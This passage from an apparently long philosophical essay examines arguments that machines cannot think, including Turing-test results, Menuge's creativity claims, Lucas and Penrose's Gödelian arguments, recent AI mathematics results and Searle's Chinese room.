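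Both of these models had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, so the test partly measures how well a model can act. The score of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, also suggests this, since it did no better than ELIZA despite being able to discuss almost any subject, which ELIZA cannot do. Judges may even identify a machine because it answers too well. In the 2023 game, Jones and Bergen found that judges based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35 per cent) and on social and emotional traits (27 per cent).

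Descartes's test requires a machine to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest person can. Unlike Turing's test, it does not require that people mistake the machine for a human being. GPT-4o failed Turing's test as Jones and Bergen ran it, but in typed conversation it comes much closer to passing Descartes's than its score suggests.

A more general objection is that people easily attribute a mind to anything that produces sentences. More than a fifth of the judges took ELIZA for a person, so some of the successes of better programs must also reflect this tendency. Rapaport describes a user who conversed with ELIZA in the character of Hamlet. Near the end the program happened to repeat one of its earlier remarks, and the user replied, "How interesting! I never thought of that!", though the insight was entirely the user's own. In 2023, people who knew more about language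 models, or had played more games, were better at detecting them. Rapaport distinguishes the ordinary judges these systems have satisfied from the sceptical experts they have not.

One version of Adler's test in *Intellect* calls for "a lengthy conversation", which is stricter than Turing's five minutes, so a follower of Adler could reasonably wait for a longer test with expert judges. But Adler's argument about *N* questions implied that a machine would break down at the first question nobody had prepared for, and an interrogator can ask several of those in five minutes.

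Typed conversation also leaves out most of Descartes's second test, since a program that can explain how to mend a roof may be unable to mend one. But he thought no machine could pass either test, and for the same reason, so a machine that passes the first is enough to discredit that reason.

### A new prediction about creativity

Some immaterialists accept that machines can talk and predict instead that they will lack other abilities. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (*Religions*, 2025), Angus Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, grants that language models produce work that people would need intelligence to produce. But he lists five powers that he thinks no physical system will have: insight into why something is true, the ability to notice that one is stuck in an endless loop, free will, knowledge of necessary truths, and what he calls non-combinatorial creativity.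 The last comes closest to Descartes's kind of prediction, because it is about what machines can produce.

Menuge argues that a physical system learns only from particular things it has encountered, so it can only extend or recombine them. A person who has the universal concept of green can detach it from grass and leaves and think of green things that have never existed. He concludes that people, unlike machines, can use universal concepts to find possible things that do not derive from anything already in the world. His examples include Leonardo da Vinci's design for a flying machine, Einstein's curved space-time, and Gödel's discovery that arithmetic can encode statements about itself.

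Menuge's first example does not support him. In his account, Leonardo knew of flying creatures and of machines, and wondered whether there could be flying machines. That idea combines two familiar ones, as the idea of a green face does. Einstein and Gödel are better examples, because each gave up an assumption that everyone else in the field had made. But Einstein could draw on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had worked out half a century earlier, and mathematicians had arrived at such geometries partly by denying one of Euclid's axioms and seeing what followed. If denying an axiom counts as deriving something from what already exists, then these discoveries were derivative too, and if it does not, a machine could do something non-derivative by the same method.

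Menuge also cites experiments on "model collapse". When researchers repeatedly trained a language model on its own output, the text degenerated, and by the ninth generation a passage about English architecture was full of references to jackrabbits. He takes this as a sign that such systems pass on human creativity and have none of their own. But nothing in the experiment filtered out bad text before the next round of training. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level entirely from games against itself. It did not degenerate, because it used wins and losses to work out which moves to keep. Menuge could reply that AlphaZero only explored games whose rules people had invented, which he counts as a lesser kind of creativity that machines can have.

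Menuge proposes testing whether a machine given only what it could get from the physical world, as people do through their senses, ever produces coherent imaginary worlds that run on different principles from ours. He conjectures that it would not. If a machine that had never been given any human stories or theories invented a consistent world with its own laws, that would clearly count against his conjecture.

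No human being has passed this test either. J. R. R. Tolkien, whose Middle-earth is one of Menuge's examples, was a scholar of Old English and had read Norse myths since he was a boy. A fairer test would let the machine learn from earlier work, as human authors and scientists do. Researchers could train a model only on writing from before some discovery that overturned a basic assumption, and see whether it made the discovery without hints. Success would count against Menuge if he dropped his claim that whenever a machine seems to find something radically new, the novelty will be traceable to a creative human being. If he keeps that claim, no result could refute him unless he says in advance what would show that the novelty did not come from a human.

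### When a machine passes

If a machine passes an immaterialist's test, the immaterialist can give up the version of the argument that relies on it. This would be a limited loss for Descartes, who also had the argument of the *Meditations*, but a much greater one for Adler. Adler held that conceptual thought must be immaterial and that conversation proves conceptual thought, so a purely material machine that conversed would show that something was wrong with his argument from universals.

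Someone who gives up conversation as the test can pick another performance, as Menuge has done. This is legitimate, but the prediction that machines will fail at it needs a better reason than the earlier predictions had. Descartes thought a machine would need an organ for every situation, and Adler thought it would need a stored reply for every question. Both assumed that a mechanism can deal only with the cases its makers prepared it for. Menuge's claim that a physical system can only recombine what it has met is a looser version of the same assumption.

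The alternative is to deny that behaviour is the criterion for thought. Adler sometimes did this. In a lecture reprinted as *Minds and Brains* (2004), he promises to concede if a machine passes Turing's test, then concludes that a machine's simulation of thought is "never more than a counterfeit", since machines are not living, conscious organisms. Yet in *Intellect* he says that whether the machine is alive has no bearing on the outcome. These positions conflict, because if a perfect performance could be counterfeit, it would not oblige him to concede anything. Ross is more consistent, since he never held that adding consists in getting the right answers. The American philosopher John Searle similarly argued that a man could give perfect replies in Chinese by following rules and understand none of them.

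This second course means that no chatbot could refute immaterialism, but it also undermines Adler's expectation that every failed attempt would make his view more probable. If success would prove nothing about whether a machine has an intellect, failure is no evidence that intellect must be immaterial.

A machine that talks also raises the question of how anyone knows that other people have intellects. Adler's answer was that they talk. An immaterialist can still use talk as evidence in the human case by pointing out that a language model has learned from what people wrote. A recording of a song is good evidence that somebody sang, but not that the loudspeaker can sing. Similarly, a model's sensible replies may be evidence of the intellects of the people whose writing it learned from.

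This is a reasonable reply, but anyone who gives it concedes that a mechanism can produce suitable answers to new questions, which Descartes denied. Children also learn to talk from other people. If a child ends up with an understanding of its own and the model does not, the difference must lie in what each has done with the words it learned from, and the immaterialist has to explain that difference without appealing to how well either talks.

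## Gödel, Lucas and Penrose: a machine that proves theorems

Descartes and Adler predicted that machines would fail at conversation, a prediction that only engineers could test. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas offered an argument that needs no such test. He claimed that a theorem the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 identifies, for every possible machine, something a human mind can do that the machine cannot. The candidate for F here is the ability to see that certain statements are true when a machine cannot prove them.

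### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, specified so exactly that a machine could check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover adding and multiplying whole numbers. The theorems of a system are the statements that can be derived from its axioms by its rules, and the system is consistent if they don't include both a statement and its denial. For every formal system there is a Turing machine that prints its theorems one after another.

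Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove or disprove every statement about whole numbers. His second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

To prove this, Gödel translated statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every formula and every proof a code number. Since checking a proof is mechanical, "*p* is the code of a proof of formula number *n*" expresses a relation between two numbers, just as "*p* is divisible by *n*" does.

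He then needed a sentence that refers to itself. Take the formula "Putting the number *x* into the blank of formula number *x* gives a sentence that has no proof". It has a blank, marked *x*, and its own code number. Suppose that number is 731, though real code numbers are far longer. Filling the blank with 731 gives "Putting the number 731 into the blank of formula number 731 gives a sentence that has no proof". Formula 731 is the one we started with, so putting 731 into its blank gives this same sentence. The sentence, usually called G, is therefore true if and only if it has no proof in the system.

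Now suppose the system proves G. Then a proof of G exists, and the system can verify any particular proof, so it also proves that G has a proof. That is the denial of G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, which makes G true. (To show that the system can't disprove G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. The American logician Barkley Rosser later managed without it by using a different sentence.)

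The second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning just given is simple enough for the system to carry out, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do.

A stronger system can prove sentences that a weaker one cannot. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on, but each system has a new sentence that it cannot prove.

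### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel compared what a machine can prove with what an idealised human mind, with unlimited time and no mistakes, could ever prove. Suppose some machine prints exactly the statements that such a mind can prove. The mind proves only truths, so the machine is consistent, and its Gödel sentence is a truth it never prints. It never prints the sentence's denial either, because the denial is false. Since the mind can prove only what the machine prints, no human being could ever prove or disprove that sentence.

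Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or certain problems about whether equations have whole-number solutions are absolutely unsolvable. Both could be true. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner agrees, in a sense. Koellner writes the assumptions about proof and truth as axioms, and the disjunction then follows by a proof due to the logician William Reinhardt.

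Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he didn't think he had proved either. According to the logician Hao Wang, who recorded their conversations, he expected a "clear proof that mind is not machine" once someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

Gödel also thought that both halves of the disjunction counted against materialism. If there are unsolvable problems, he argued, mathematics is not a human creation, because a creator knows everything about what he has created. This argument is weak, since people invented chess and do not know whether White can force a win. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which Gödel took to be a finite machine made of neurons. This argument is better, but it depends on the brain being such a machine.

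### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) claimed to prove the half of the disjunction that Gödel believed but had not proved. His argument has five steps.

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
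3. A human being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So this machine cannot do everything that a mind can do.
5. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer might respond by adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but this produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even if the engineer installs a rule that adds each new Gödel sentence automatically, the enlarged system is still incomplete, because a definite rule generates the additions and Gödel's method therefore applies to the whole system.

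Turing had discussed this line of thought in 1950 as "the mathematical objection" to thinking machines. He replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who catches out one machine has not triumphed over all machines at once, since another might have answered correctly. Lucas answers that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. Anyone who says that the mind is a machine must mean a particular machine, and one difference between the two is enough to refute them. It is consistent to say that a person can beat each machine but not all of them together, just as every number has a larger one though no number is larger than all of them. This is a good answer to Turing's second point if a person really can beat each machine.

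### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that as well. To know a truth the machine can't prove, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960), before Lucas's paper appeared, against a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

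Nobody has a general way of knowing whether a formal system is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Suppose we add it to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and Peano arithmetic can confirm this by checking the finitely many pairs of smaller numbers, so the new system contradicts itself. Anyone who could see that the system was consistent could therefore see that the conjecture was true. Koellner makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, another unsolved problem about prime numbers. A mind that could tell whether any given system was consistent would surpass all machines, but Lucas cannot start by assuming that human minds can do this.

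Lucas was aware of the gap. "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are," he writes, and then argues that we are. Putnam had suggested to him that human beings might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. Lucas replies that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, while people accept some statements and reject others. He compares people's contradictions to the occasional malfunctions of a machine, because people withdraw something when they notice a contradiction. The second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, and he thinks a mind may have good informal reasons for believing it is consistent.

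These are fair points about people, but people determined to remove contradictions can still miss some. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Even if Lucas knows that he is consistent, he can't infer from this that a given machine is consistent unless he knows that he *is* that machine. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that Gödel's theorem allows that a person may be a machine but be unable to know which one. This inability wouldn't be very surprising if the machine's program were as complicated as a brain.

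Koellner gives this possibility a mathematical form. He grants Lucas an idealised mind that knows every truth of elementary logic, most of which have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. The mind also draws every consequence of what it knows, never errs, and, whenever it knows something, knows that it knows it. These assumptions imply that the mind cannot know of any particular machine that it is that machine. But Reinhardt showed that they are consistent with the mind being a machine. In 2000 Timothy Carlson showed that they are even consistent with the mind knowing that it is a machine, just as someone can know that one of a thousand lottery tickets will win without knowing which.

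So Lucas's conclusion does not follow from these assumptions alone. His defenders need a further assumption, and Koellner finds none in what they have written. He is also sceptical about the idealisation. Any actual person proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and a machine could print the list. Like Aquinas's argument from endless numbers, Lucas's depends on what people could do with unlimited time and paper.

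### Penrose's arguments

The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He considered the possibility that mathematicians all decide what is true by following the same algorithm, or mechanical procedure. He thought they could understand this algorithm, because mathematicians do not accept results on the authority of mysterious rules, and every step of a proof must reduce to something obvious. They could therefore see that the algorithm was sound, meaning that it yielded only truths. But then they could also see that its Gödel sentence was true, even though the algorithm could not yield that sentence.

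Penrose's argument requires mathematicians to know that the algorithm is sound, and therefore consistent, just as Lucas's requires them to know that the machine is consistent. His reason for thinking they could know this confuses understanding each step of a written proof with understanding the brain process by which a mathematician found or checked it. Every step may be obvious even though nobody understands that process. He later claimed, more carefully, that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm, which leaves open that they use one whose soundness they can't know.

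In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to rule out the possibility that people reason by a formal system whose soundness they cannot recognize. A formal system consists of axioms and rules, he argued, and people could hardly be relying on axioms and rules that they found dubious on inspection. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that the machine might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a network of artificial neurons, that processes a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can construct a formal system with the same output, but its rules may be as complicated as the network itself, and no one could tell by looking at them whether they were sound.

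In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) grants that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but thinks it very far-fetched. It would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and no such question affected our ancestors' survival. He suggests that natural selection must have favoured a general capacity for understanding. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the capacity is non-computational. A program that learns is also general, and can become good at tasks it wasn't designed for.

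Some critics appeal instead to the fact that mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and do so by reference to an ideal standard of proof. He asks how they could recognise a non-computational ideal if they were only computers. But a computer may approach an ideal without ever fully reaching it, and Penrose himself says that it "may perhaps seem not unreasonable" that human mathematicians are like this.

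*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which most reviewers missed. In it, a mathematician considers a formal system F. "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of proof available to humans".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". Given the supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
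4. But I have just reasoned from "I am F" to that sentence by human methods. F′ has all those methods, and "I am F" as well, so F′ can prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

Step 2 now requires the mathematician to know that human methods of proof, whatever they are, are sound, but no longer to inspect F and find it consistent. Chalmers regards this as a real improvement but thinks that even this much self-knowledge leads to a contradiction. Let H be the sentence "I do not believe H". A person who believed H would notice believing it, and so would believe both H and its denial. A consistent person therefore does not believe H, which makes H true. But anyone certain of being consistent can follow this reasoning and come to believe H, which makes them inconsistent.

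Chalmers concludes that the contradiction in Penrose's argument comes from certainty about one's own soundness, not from the supposition that one is the formal system F. His reasoning does not assume that the believer is a machine, so an immaterial intellect that could do arithmetic and was certain of its own consistency would face the same contradiction.

Penrose replies that the mathematician needs to be sound only about statements that a particular computation never stops. Gödel sentences can be put in this form, since they amount to saying that a search for a certain proof would go on for ever. H cannot be put in this form, so the contradiction does not arise.

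Logicians have since tried to determine whether the restricted argument is valid. The argument requires a theory of truth that covers sentences that mention truth. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the premises are inconsistent if truth and knowability are unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions either undermine the reasoning or require further assumptions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a system in which Penrose's argument is invalid and neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be proved or refuted. Corradini and Galvan have defended the two steps that Koellner rejects, arguing that the formulas in those steps can be read as being about arithmetic.

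Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, uses a different theory of truth to prove that the mind is not a machine. The proof relies on the liar sentence L, "L is not true". In Stern's chosen theory, "L or not L" is not true. Every machine that uses ordinary logic proves "L or not L", but the idealised mind proves only truths, so the mind is not one of those machines. This result falls some way short of what Gödel hoped for. The proof does not consider machines with a weaker logic, although the theory gives a truthful mind a reason to be more like them. Stern also points out that the theory proves some sentences that are not true by its own standard, and that it cannot prove the truth of "the mind is not a machine".

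### Non-computable physics

Even a successful argument of this kind would show only that the mind does something no Turing machine can do. To conclude that the intellect is immaterial, one must add the premise that no physical thing can do it either, which Penrose denies. He says that nobody could have been more of an "anti-mystic" than he was when he first gave up the idea that the mind is a computer, in the early 1950s. He concluded that the brain does something non-computable and that physicists have not yet found the law responsible.

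Penrose's proposal starts from quantum theory, in which a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. He thinks that gravity makes large superpositions unstable, so that they collapse into one of the alternatives. He suggests that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, and that it follows a non-computable law and affects the connections between the cells. He offers no such law, and he admits that explaining how delicate quantum states could survive in microtubules and spread from one cell to another is a fundamental problem.

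Most physicists would expect the brain to be computable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute any function a physical process can calculate. He argues that everything known to physics obeys quantum mechanics, and that ordinary computers can simulate any quantum system, however slowly. Penrose replies that quantum mechanics is incomplete.

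Logic does not guarantee the thesis either. In *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, Svozil describes a machine whose first step takes half a minute and whose every later step takes half as long as the one before, so that it would complete infinitely many steps in one minute. It could then determine whether any given computation ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in general. Svozil thinks that no commonly accepted physical principle rules out such a machine in advance, though he considers the objection that it would need infinite energy.

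An immaterialist who uses Gödel's theorem therefore needs the physical Church–Turing thesis as a premise, a conjecture about nature that the theorem does not support. If Penrose is right instead, a brain emulation on an ordinary computer would lack something the brain has, but engineers might one day build a device that used the same physics.

Lucas goes further than Adler, who dismissed the idea that an immaterial factor could get into a machine. He accepts that a sufficiently complicated machine might begin to have "a mind of its own" and answer the Gödel question correctly. He thinks its makers would then have created a mind, as parents do, and that it would no longer count as a machine because its behaviour would not follow from the workings of its parts. On this definition, no machine could ever have a mind, but something people built from electronic components could.

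### Machines that do research mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for the best school-age mathematicians, has six problems that require full proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three after people translated the problems into Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of that year's six, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

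These problems have known answers, so open problems are a stricter test. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, which is useful but different from solving the problems.

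Machines have produced new results too. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise computer programs, had found a way to arrange 593 spheres in eleven-dimensional space so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous best arrangement had 592, and anyone can check the new one by calculation.

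None of this affects the logical argument. Lucas allowed in 1961 that a machine might be far better than a human mind in nearly all respects and still have one sentence it could not prove. A program that proves theorems in Lean works within a single formal system. If that system is consistent, the program cannot prove the system's Gödel sentence, but neither could a mathematician who kept to Lean's rules. Outside Lean, a language model can write out Gödel's reasoning and assert that the system is consistent, on the same informal grounds people give. Lucas would say that the model as a whole has another Gödel sentence, and his critics would again ask how anyone could know that the model is consistent.

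The results do matter for claims about insight. Penrose holds that mathematicians perceive the ideas behind the symbols, and that this takes a conscious understanding which no computation can provide. If he is right, machines should manage routine calculation but get stuck wherever a problem needs a new idea. Every new theorem that a machine proves without copying the main idea from a human counts against that expectation, and when the proof is in Lean, people can check that it is correct without trusting the company.

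A correct proof does not show that whoever produced it understands it, since a student can copy one out without seeing why it works. Menuge's list of powers that machines will always lack begins with insight into why something is true. But a teacher can usually expose a student who has only copied by changing the problem slightly. If a machine can also solve the changed problem, anyone who still denies that it understands needs a reason that does not depend on which theorems it can prove.

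## Searle: a man following rules in Chinese

Searle (1980) gave such a reason in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He described a man who gives perfect answers in a language he doesn't understand, and who would keep doing so no matter how the questioner varied the questions.

Searle was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a store of general information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that a computer running such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this view "strong AI". He had no objection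 to "weak AI", the use of programs as tools for studying the mind.

### The room and the rule book

Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass him a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another and for handing certain symbols back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the first batch is a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

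The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His answers seem equally good to them in both languages, but he understands only the English. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the man lacks. He says that the computer's understanding is zero, rather than partial like his own understanding of German.

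The man in Searle's room has "a lot of scratch paper and pencils for doing calculations", so he can follow rules for writing symbols down, comparing them with earlier ones and changing them through any number of steps before he hands anything back. The eight rules of the two-state adder, for example, would let him do sums written in two unfamiliar marks, including sums nobody had done before, without knowing that he was doing arithmetic. People often summarise the room as a giant phrase book, in which the man finds the question and copies out the reply printed next to it, but the American philosopher Ned Block described that sort of machine, not Searle. Searle means his argument to cover any program a Turing machine could run. Adler's argument about *N* questions is therefore no objection to the room.

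The rule book could even be a language model. After training, a model such as LLaMa-3.1-405B is a fixed list of 405 billion numbers, with instructions for multiplying and adding. The man could follow these by hand, but each word or part of a word would take him roughly 800 billion steps, or more than 25,000 years at one step a second. Searle thinks this slowness is irrelevant, because thinking slowly is still thinking.

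### From form to meaning

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, sets out the argument as premises, which come to this:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have meaning. A thought about an election is *about* the election. (Philosophers call this feature of thoughts "intentionality".)
3. Form alone is not enough for meaning.
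4. So running a program is not, by itself, enough for having a mind.

The words "by itself" matter, because Searle doesn't rule out thinking computers. He says that brains think and can be described as running programs. He denies only that they think *because* they run programs.

The first premise is true of a program written in a book. A running program, however, is a physical process in which each step causes the next, and functionalists can say that this pattern of causes is what makes something a mind. Searle replies that symbols considered as symbols have no causal powers, and that anyone who appeals to the powers of the hardware has given up strong AI, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter. But there is a position in between, which is that the material hardly matters but the way it is arranged has physical effects. A brass key and a steel key, for example, open the same lock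 because they have the same shape.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, object that this premise nearly restates the conclusion and assumes a negative answer to the question strong AI researchers were investigating. Searle answers that it is a logical truth. The man can decide that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone looking through the window can read them as stock market predictions, and nothing in the symbols makes either reading correct. Searle had made a similar point about his stomach, which takes things in, transforms them and produces an output, so an observer could treat it as processing information too.

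This is convincing for a few marks on paper, but less so for a long conversation. Anyone who understands Chinese can read the man's replies with a dictionary printed before the conversation began. To read the same replies as a sensible game of chess, someone would almost certainly have to keep changing the code to prevent illegal moves, and would be doing the thinking themselves. This suggests that some readings are less arbitrary than others, though it doesn't prove that the room understands Chinese.

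### Does the whole room understand?

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle finds it hard to take seriously the idea that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, form a system that does. His main answer is to imagine that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him.

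This last step is a mistake, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports the philosopher Jack Copeland's example that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve them if asked. Searle considers the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answers that the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that is what the *man* knows about the symbols, and it doesn't settle whether anything else in him knows more.

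David Cole, another American philosopher, imagines the people outside asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The man might be a tall American who had toast, while the replies describe a short retired teacher in Chengdu who had noodles. The answers are not his, since his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. If they express anyone's thoughts, they express someone else's, so the man's failure to understand them is not evidence that nobody does.

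Cole adds that the same program might answer questions in Korean as a different character, who denies knowing any Chinese. The two characters have incompatible traits, so they can't both be identical with the man or with the whole system. He infers that any mind answering the questions would be distinct from both the man and the system, and created by the running program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. Cole and Block both compare the man who has memorised the rules to a case of multiple personality.

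Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could arise from the man's work without affecting his own consciousness. That does sound strange, but the man's situation is strange too. If he had memorised a language model, he would have 405 billion numbers in his head and could do hundreds of billions of calculations with them without losing his place. Nobody has met such a person, so our intuitions about what could not be going on in his head are weak evidence. Cole also reverses the thought experiment by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. None of them understands English, and they would find it implausible that together they produced somebody who did.

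None of this shows that the room understands Chinese. Searle complains that the only reason for thinking it does is that it behaves like a Chinese speaker, which is the kind of evidence he is questioning. This is a fair objection to people who rely on behaviour alone. But Searle claims to have proved that no program is enough for understanding. To prove that, he has to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and he has shown only that the man doesn't.

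### The robot and other people

Critics at Yale suggested connecting the computer to the world. If it were put in a robot with a television camera and arms, they argued, it could see hamburgers and pick them up, and its word for "hamburger" would mean something. Searle points out that they have already conceded that thinking isn't just manipulating symbols. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he receives only symbols and doesn't know where they come from or what they do.

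The American philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that the program alone was not enough. But he thought Searle had tried only one way of connecting symbols to the world, through a man who has no idea what is going on, and that its failure didn't show that every other way would fail. Externalists would add that the symbols can refer to things in the world even if the man doesn't know where they come from, just as a footprint is a print of the boot that made it even if no one knows which boot that was.

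However, a causal connection might settle what a symbol refers to without making anyone understand it. A boot leaves a print in mud, but the mud doesn't understand anything about boots. Anyone who thinks the robot understands Chinese therefore has to say what else is needed. The philosopher Tim Crane suggests that if the man memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. He probably would, but he would be using an understanding of people and hamburgers that he already had.

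Another reply, about other minds, is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves just as well, we should say that it understands too. Searle answers that he is asking *what* we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they have it. He also thinks we use evidence besides behaviour, since we attribute thoughts to dogs partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. He admits that we couldn't resist attributing thoughts to a robot that behaved exactly like a person, but thinks we would stop once we learned that a program explained its behaviour.

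If a fluent visitor arrived from another planet, we would assume that it understood us without knowing what was in its head. Finding a mechanism there would not obviously be a reason to change our minds, since neuroscientists expect to find one in human heads too. Searle can reply that we already know that the human mechanism produces understanding. But each of us knows this directly only in our own case, and that doesn't tell us whether the understanding depends on the cells or on their organisation.

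The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem that if something could behave as though it understood without understanding, natural selection could not favour understanding over the behaviour alone. Searle could reply that understanding may be how nerve cells produce this behaviour, even if other things can produce it differently.

### Water pipes in place of neurons

The reply that matters most for uploading is about a program that simulates a brain instead of using scripts about restaurants. Suppose it simulates every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If she understands the story, it seems odd to deny that the simulation does.

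Searle says this is a strange reply for a believer in strong AI, who is supposed to think we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagines the man operating a network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and after the right "firings" the answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone claims that the two together do, the man can again operate the whole system in his imagination. Searle concludes that the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding.

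The man hardly matters here, since he only operates the valves. The example depends on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz relied on the same feeling in the early eighteenth century when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, which a visitor could walk around inside. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception, and Leibniz concluded that machines can't have perceptions.

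A visitor to an enlarged brain would see only cells releasing chemicals, which look no more like understanding than the pipes do. Leibniz could accept this because he didn't think matter could perceive, but Searle can't, because he holds that brains produce understanding. Either the feeling that the pipes don't understand is reliable and also counts against Searle's own view of the brain, or it is unreliable and gives his argument very little support.

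Searle later replaced the pipes with a gymnasium full of English speakers who know no Chinese and pass messages to one another as the units of an artificial neural network do. Churchland and Churchland reply that "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does". They also calculate that simulating a human brain with one person per connection would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of over 10,000 earths, because the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of more than 10³ connections each. They think that if someone did build such a system and it copied a brain faithfully, we should presume that it would think, though they admit there is no guarantee.

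Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to an imaginary critic of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light and declares the theory refuted. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is about 10¹⁵ times too low to see. Understanding in a very slow Chinese room might be equally hard to notice. Searle answers that the theory of light is about physical causes, while symbols have no physical powers. That answer is reasonable if "program" means something abstract, but a physical system running the program, even one made of water pipes, does have physical powers.

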